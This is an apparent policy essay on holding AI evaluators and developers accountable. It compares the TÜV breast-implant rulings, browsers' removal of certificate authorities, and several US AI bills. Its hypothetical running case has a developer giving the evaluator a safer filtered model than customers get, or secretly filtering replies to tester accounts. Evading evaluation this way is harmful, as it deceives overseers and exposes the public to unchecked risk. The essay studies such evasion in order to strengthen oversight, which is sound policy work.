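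A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In February 2017, in case C-219/15, the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Mezher (2017) points out in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the ruling did more to clarify TÜV's role than to settle its liability.

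National courts then reached very different results:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable |
| July 2015 | French appeal court | TÜV not liable |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | TÜV not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | 2015 judgment quashed |
| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | A certifier can be liable to patients in principle; a health insurer's case sent back |
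| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable in a separate group of claims |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Three appeal courts' judgments quashed in part or in full; new hearing in Lyon |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | A certifier can be liable for inspections that it should have made |

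The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that distributors and several hundred patients had joined the first French case. After the 2015 reversal, hundreds of women faced repaying their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

TÜV's liability depended largely on what it could have noticed. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that TÜV had said it checked PIP's raw-material records. The French court therefore thought TÜV should have investigated further, and might have found that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In the running case, ordinary customers' replies are equivalent to those purchase records, since they would have shown A that the two versions differed.

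TÜV says its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that it was itself a victim. French criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV. But CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns certifiers that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect them if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

The February 2021 ruling also shows why people need proof of what they received. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court admitted claims from 13,456 women and turned away 6,205 whose documents did not show they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the award at €3,000 for each successful claimant, or about €40 million in all. Victims of the blackout would have a similar problem if the developer had not signed its model's replies, because they could not easily prove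 which version helped the attackers.

TÜV's liability also depended on dates. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that several hundred of the 2,500 women in the Paris case fell outside the period for which the court held TÜV responsible. The Cour de cassation (2023) found that another ruling contradicted itself because it blamed TÜV for certified sales from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004.

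Both sides found something to welcome in the 2023 judgments. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's responsibility, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed the parts that the court had quashed. The 2024 rulings favor the patients. Under them, a certifier can be liable if unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for, could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

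The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made some of the disputed checks mandatory. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material matches the number of finished products. These rules make a certifier's failure much easier to prove. AI regulators should likewise require evaluators to compare the model they test with the version customers use, so that victims do not have to spend years arguing over whether A should have thought to do so.

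### How browsers remove a certificate authority

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank and not an impostor. Private companies and non-profits called certificate authorities vouch for a site's identity by issuing digital certificates, and browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. Nearly any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority puts all websites at risk.

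In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on internet users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell browser makers. The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a special check for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt within a month.

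Most websites had no such check, so Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to several logs, which different organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, normally within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these timestamps in the finished certificate, and the website presents it to each visitor's browser.
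4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough valid timestamps.
5. Each log combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs, as the evaluators did with their requests, and signs the final fingerprint. About 30 fingerprints are enough to prove that one certificate is among a billion.
6. Website owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. They also check that each new version of a log still contains everything in the old one.

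The logs make a false certificate hard to hide, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google found a certificate for its own site that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. In early 2017 a researcher found more improper certificates in the logs. Google questioned at least 30,000 certificates that Symantec and its partners had issued, although Symantec said only 127 were faulty. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and Chrome phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates during 2018.

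Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates later that year, even though there was no known attack. It cited years of rule violations and broken promises to improve. Mozilla later did the same for Firefox. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to switch. The log timestamps prevented Entrust from backdating new certificates to avoid the deadline.

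These removals worked partly because the evidence was public and browser makers did not have to prove in court that anyone had suffered harm. If a few browser makers reject an authority, its certificates are nearly useless, and a website can get a replacement elsewhere within hours, sometimes for free. Symantec's removal took more than a year because so many sites used it, which made it harder to replace than DigiNotar.

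AI evaluation has few of these advantages. The reports are often confidential, and a new evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Among companies, the cloud providers that sell access to models are best placed to act as browsers do, but some of them also develop models or own shares in developers. Government buyers are better candidates, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits by accredited auditors for high-stakes uses. A buyer with such a rule could refuse new reports from an evaluator that has failed and give developers a few months to replace that evaluator's old reports.

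The web's arrangement also gave a few companies a great deal of power. Hundreds of organizations may help to issue and check certificates, but Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla largely decide which authorities survive. Google also runs its own logs and certificate authority. An authority that loses its place can argue its case on public mailing lists but cannot appeal to an independent body. In 2024 the EU limited this power by requiring browsers to recognize certain certificates from authorities that member states approve. Many security researchers objected that governments might use the rule to protect a bad authority. If AI's large buyers are given similar power over evaluators, they should have to give written reasons for removing one and allow a quick appeal, with the removal staying in force in the meantime.

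### California's shrinking legal shield

Some proposals would change what the developer has to pay when an evaluation was wrong. California's SB 813 went through three versions of this idea. If the power company sued the developer, the evaluation would have had a different effect under each:

- Under an early version, according to the law firm Pillsbury, certification gave the developer a defense against claims for injury and property damage, except where the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. The developer could defeat a claim of mere carelessness by showing its certificate.
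- A version summarized by CalMatters instead created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The power company would have had to overcome that presumption, perhaps with evidence that customers never had the filter.
- Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit met a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can tell the court about the audit, and the power company can point out what it missed.

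The final version is the safest because audits vary so much in depth. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions could not plausibly prevent. The case is weaker for the missing filter, which was easy to prevent.

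The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a voluntary framework, but without the shield, developers have much less reason to volunteer.

California also gained a way to punish auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that, from 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" AI audits in the state. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct, and the state agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration therefore works somewhat like a license. But the enacted text of SB 813, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, defines covered audits as only those of controls needed to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an auditor could lose its registration and still carry out voluntary tests.

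### Fines that miss the evaluator

Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 315, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that injured people cannot sue under the law. The audit requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of a company's revenue for the year. The firm mentions no penalty for a careless auditor.

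The FRONTIER Act would be much harsher on developers. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day, so withholding records from an IVO for 30 days could cost it $30 million. An IVO would face no fine under section 5, even for a deliberate lie. The July text from the US House of Representatives forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misrepresentations or omissions, but its civil penalties cover only developers. Other federal laws make it a crime to lie to the government, but a prosecutor would have to prove intent. Brundage and colleagues would let an oversight body fine auditors for serious violations, adding a penalty between a warning and the loss of a license.

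### Immunity and automatic revocation in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(q) of the bill's July text would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. People could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury that its willful misconduct had caused. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that a June 2026 discussion draft already contained a liability shield for IVOs.

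The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a US law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under it, the IVO must have intentionally acted to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The injured person would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill and the regulator's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

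Injured people would also have trouble getting evidence. They could not demand the IVO's records until the court had rejected any request by the IVO to dismiss the case. The bill exempts the unredacted reports and supporting materials from public records requests. In practice, a victim might have to show that A had acted with a wrongful purpose before seeing any of A's files.

The immunity would produce some odd results. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The $50 million blackout would probably fall below that, so businesses could sue A under ordinary state law. But A would probably be immune if a blackout destroyed $2 billion of property. Since the exception covers only death and serious injury, the owners of that property could not sue A even if it had lied.

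Specialists B to E might have no immunity. They would take on A's legal obligations for their parts of the work, but the bill gives immunity only to a licensed IVO. A court might extend immunity to them because, under the bill, a subcontractor stands in the IVO's place, but a small firm would be unwise to rely on that.

In return, the bill would make it easy for an IVO to lose its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license after finding that models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep it only by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair, and that the models failed because the developer refused to make that repair.

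Under this rule, a careful IVO could lose its license through bad luck. An IVO that misses only 5 percent of faulty models has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one if it examines ten faulty models over several years (1 − 0.95^10). It would lose its license even if a developer had deceived it in a way no competent evaluator would have noticed. To protect itself, it might list every conceivable weakness in its reports, making the serious ones hard to find. Revocation should depend on whether the IVO did what a competent evaluator would have done.

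The reluctance to remove an evaluator that is hard to replace has a precedent in accounting. After US prosecutors won a conviction of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002, the firm collapsed and only four very large accounting firms remained. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year, prosecutors reached a $456 million settlement with KPMG, one of the remaining four, over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial.

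The bill allows rules on lesser corrective action, and the regulator should write them. One model is the penalty Germany's audit regulator imposed in 2023 on EY, which had audited the fraudulent payments company Wirecard. It fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other major companies. EY could keep its existing clients, much as Entrust's old certificates kept working.

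### For and against immunity

Supporters of immunity worry that nobody will audit models without it. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm. Auditors might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest models, which most need outside scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, such refusals could stop the system from starting, because the duty to hire an IVO begins only after the regulator has licensed one with the capacity to accept the work.

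In July 2010, a new US law exposed credit rating agencies to greater liability for ratings that appeared in official documents for bond sales, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. Other rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, and public sales of those bonds stalled. Within days, the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

Opponents of immunity can reply that ordinary American law already limits evaluators' liability. Since a 1931 New York case, courts have often refused to let strangers who lost money sue auditors for carelessness. They are more willing to allow lawsuits over physical injuries. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had put its seal of approval on them. TÜV still certifies medical devices after more than a decade of lawsuits, but it is large enough to bear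 costs that would ruin a small AI evaluator.

Besides compensating victims, lawsuits bring in people with a strong reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, and they can force the evaluator to open its files when the regulator would rather not demand them. In the earlier example, A stood to gain $2 million from a false report and lose $10 million if caught, so a 20 percent chance of detection was enough to deter it. If $5 million of that loss was damages, immunity from lawsuits would raise the necessary chance of detection to 40 percent, and the regulator would have to achieve the whole increase through more inspections.

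Immunity for evaluators is easier to defend if victims can still recover their losses from someone else. Section 5(q) does not protect the developer, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. US nuclear law offers one possible model for avoiding this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a plant operator's insurance also covers its suppliers' liability, and if the damages from an accident exceed that insurance, all the operators contribute to a common fund. A law could require large AI developers to join a similar fund in return for their evaluators' immunity.

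Without such a fund, a cap on damages would be better than near-total immunity. German law caps what auditors owe for ordinary carelessness. After the Wirecard scandal, lawmakers raised the cap for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. An AI law could set the cap at the amount of insurance evaluators can realistically buy, and remove it for those who skip a check the rules expressly require.

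### Safe harbors for good-faith testers

A safe harbor legally protects people who meet certain conditions. It is narrower than immunity and protects testers mainly from the companies they test. A developer might sue an evaluator over an honest report that lowered its share price. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would probably not protect the evaluator, because it covers only losses from a catastrophe.

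Developers can also punish testers without going to court. In the running case, anyone could have discovered the missing filter by sending 600 harmful requests through a customer account. But those requests would look like criminal misuse to the developer's detectors, and the developer might close the account before the test was complete. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbors to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Testers would have to follow disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

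If testers have to register their accounts with the developer, the developer can give those accounts the filtered version of the model. Testers should register with the regulator instead. If the developer then closes a tester's account, the regulator can confirm who the tester is and have the account restored.

### Insurance for evaluators

Holding an evaluator liable does little for victims if the evaluator can't pay. If A has $1 million in assets and a court awards the blackout's victims $50 million, they will get at most $1 million between them. For this reason, EU law generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance. AI regulators could make this insurance a condition of a license.

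An insurer would also have a reason to check A's work. It could charge less if A routinely compared versions, or refuse to renew the policy after a bad evaluation. But insurance can protect careless evaluators as well as victims, so A should have to pay the first part of any claim itself. Insurers usually exclude deliberate fraud, so victims would be left with little in the worst cases.

Price may be a bigger obstacle. If an insurer charged 2 percent of the maximum payout, a $20 million policy would cost A $400,000 a year, about the fee for one audit at the lowest level of assurance. Insurers have little experience to base a price on and may decline to offer a policy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from general policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage.

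### The running case after the blackout

The table compares what could happen to A and the developer after the blackout. In every row except the last, A could also face a lawsuit under ordinary law, because the damage is too small for the FRONTIER Act's immunity to apply.

| Regime | Who can make A explain itself? | What evidence can they get? | What can A lose? | What can the developer lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
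| Private contract | The developer | Whatever the contract provides | Reputation and future work | Customers; damages under ordinary law |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Nobody under the audit law; the Attorney General can pursue the developer | The redacted audit report, unless a court orders more | No specific penalty | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, if it broke the law |
| California | The state agency; from 2029, the Attorney General on referral | A's application, annual reports and misconduct complaints | Its designation; from 2029, also its registration | No penalty under the two audit laws; a court can consider the audit in a lawsuit |
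| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary | The full report and A's supporting materials, for at least five years | Its license | Up to $1 million a day for each violation; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| French-style liability | Injured people and businesses, through a court | Records that the court orders A to produce | Damages to each successful claimant | Damages; its managers may face criminal charges for fraud |

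In any regime where investigators can see the files, the developer should answer first, because its executive signed the statement that customers had the committed system. Its release records will show whether someone left out the filter by mistake or deliberately gave A a safer version. Investigators should then ask for A's list of versions, the records of its customer account, and the report from C, whose job was to compare the two.

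If C never made the comparison, C is accountable for neglecting that task. A is accountable for the whole result and has to explain why it signed without the comparison. Under the FRONTIER Act, A would lose its license, and the businesses could sue A for carelessness, although they could not sue if the blackout had destroyed $2 billion of property.

If C found the difference and A left it out of the report, A broke the ban on knowing omissions. C's signed dissent would then protect C and be the best evidence against A. A should also face a large fine for such conduct, but the FRONTIER Act provides none.

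The developer may instead have recognized C's customer account and secretly sent it filtered replies. A court that followed the French rulings would ask whether A had overlooked a warning sign, such as complaints from other customers. If there was no warning sign and A had made every required check, A should keep its license and the developer should bear the loss. The July text would still require revocation, because A had not identified the fault.
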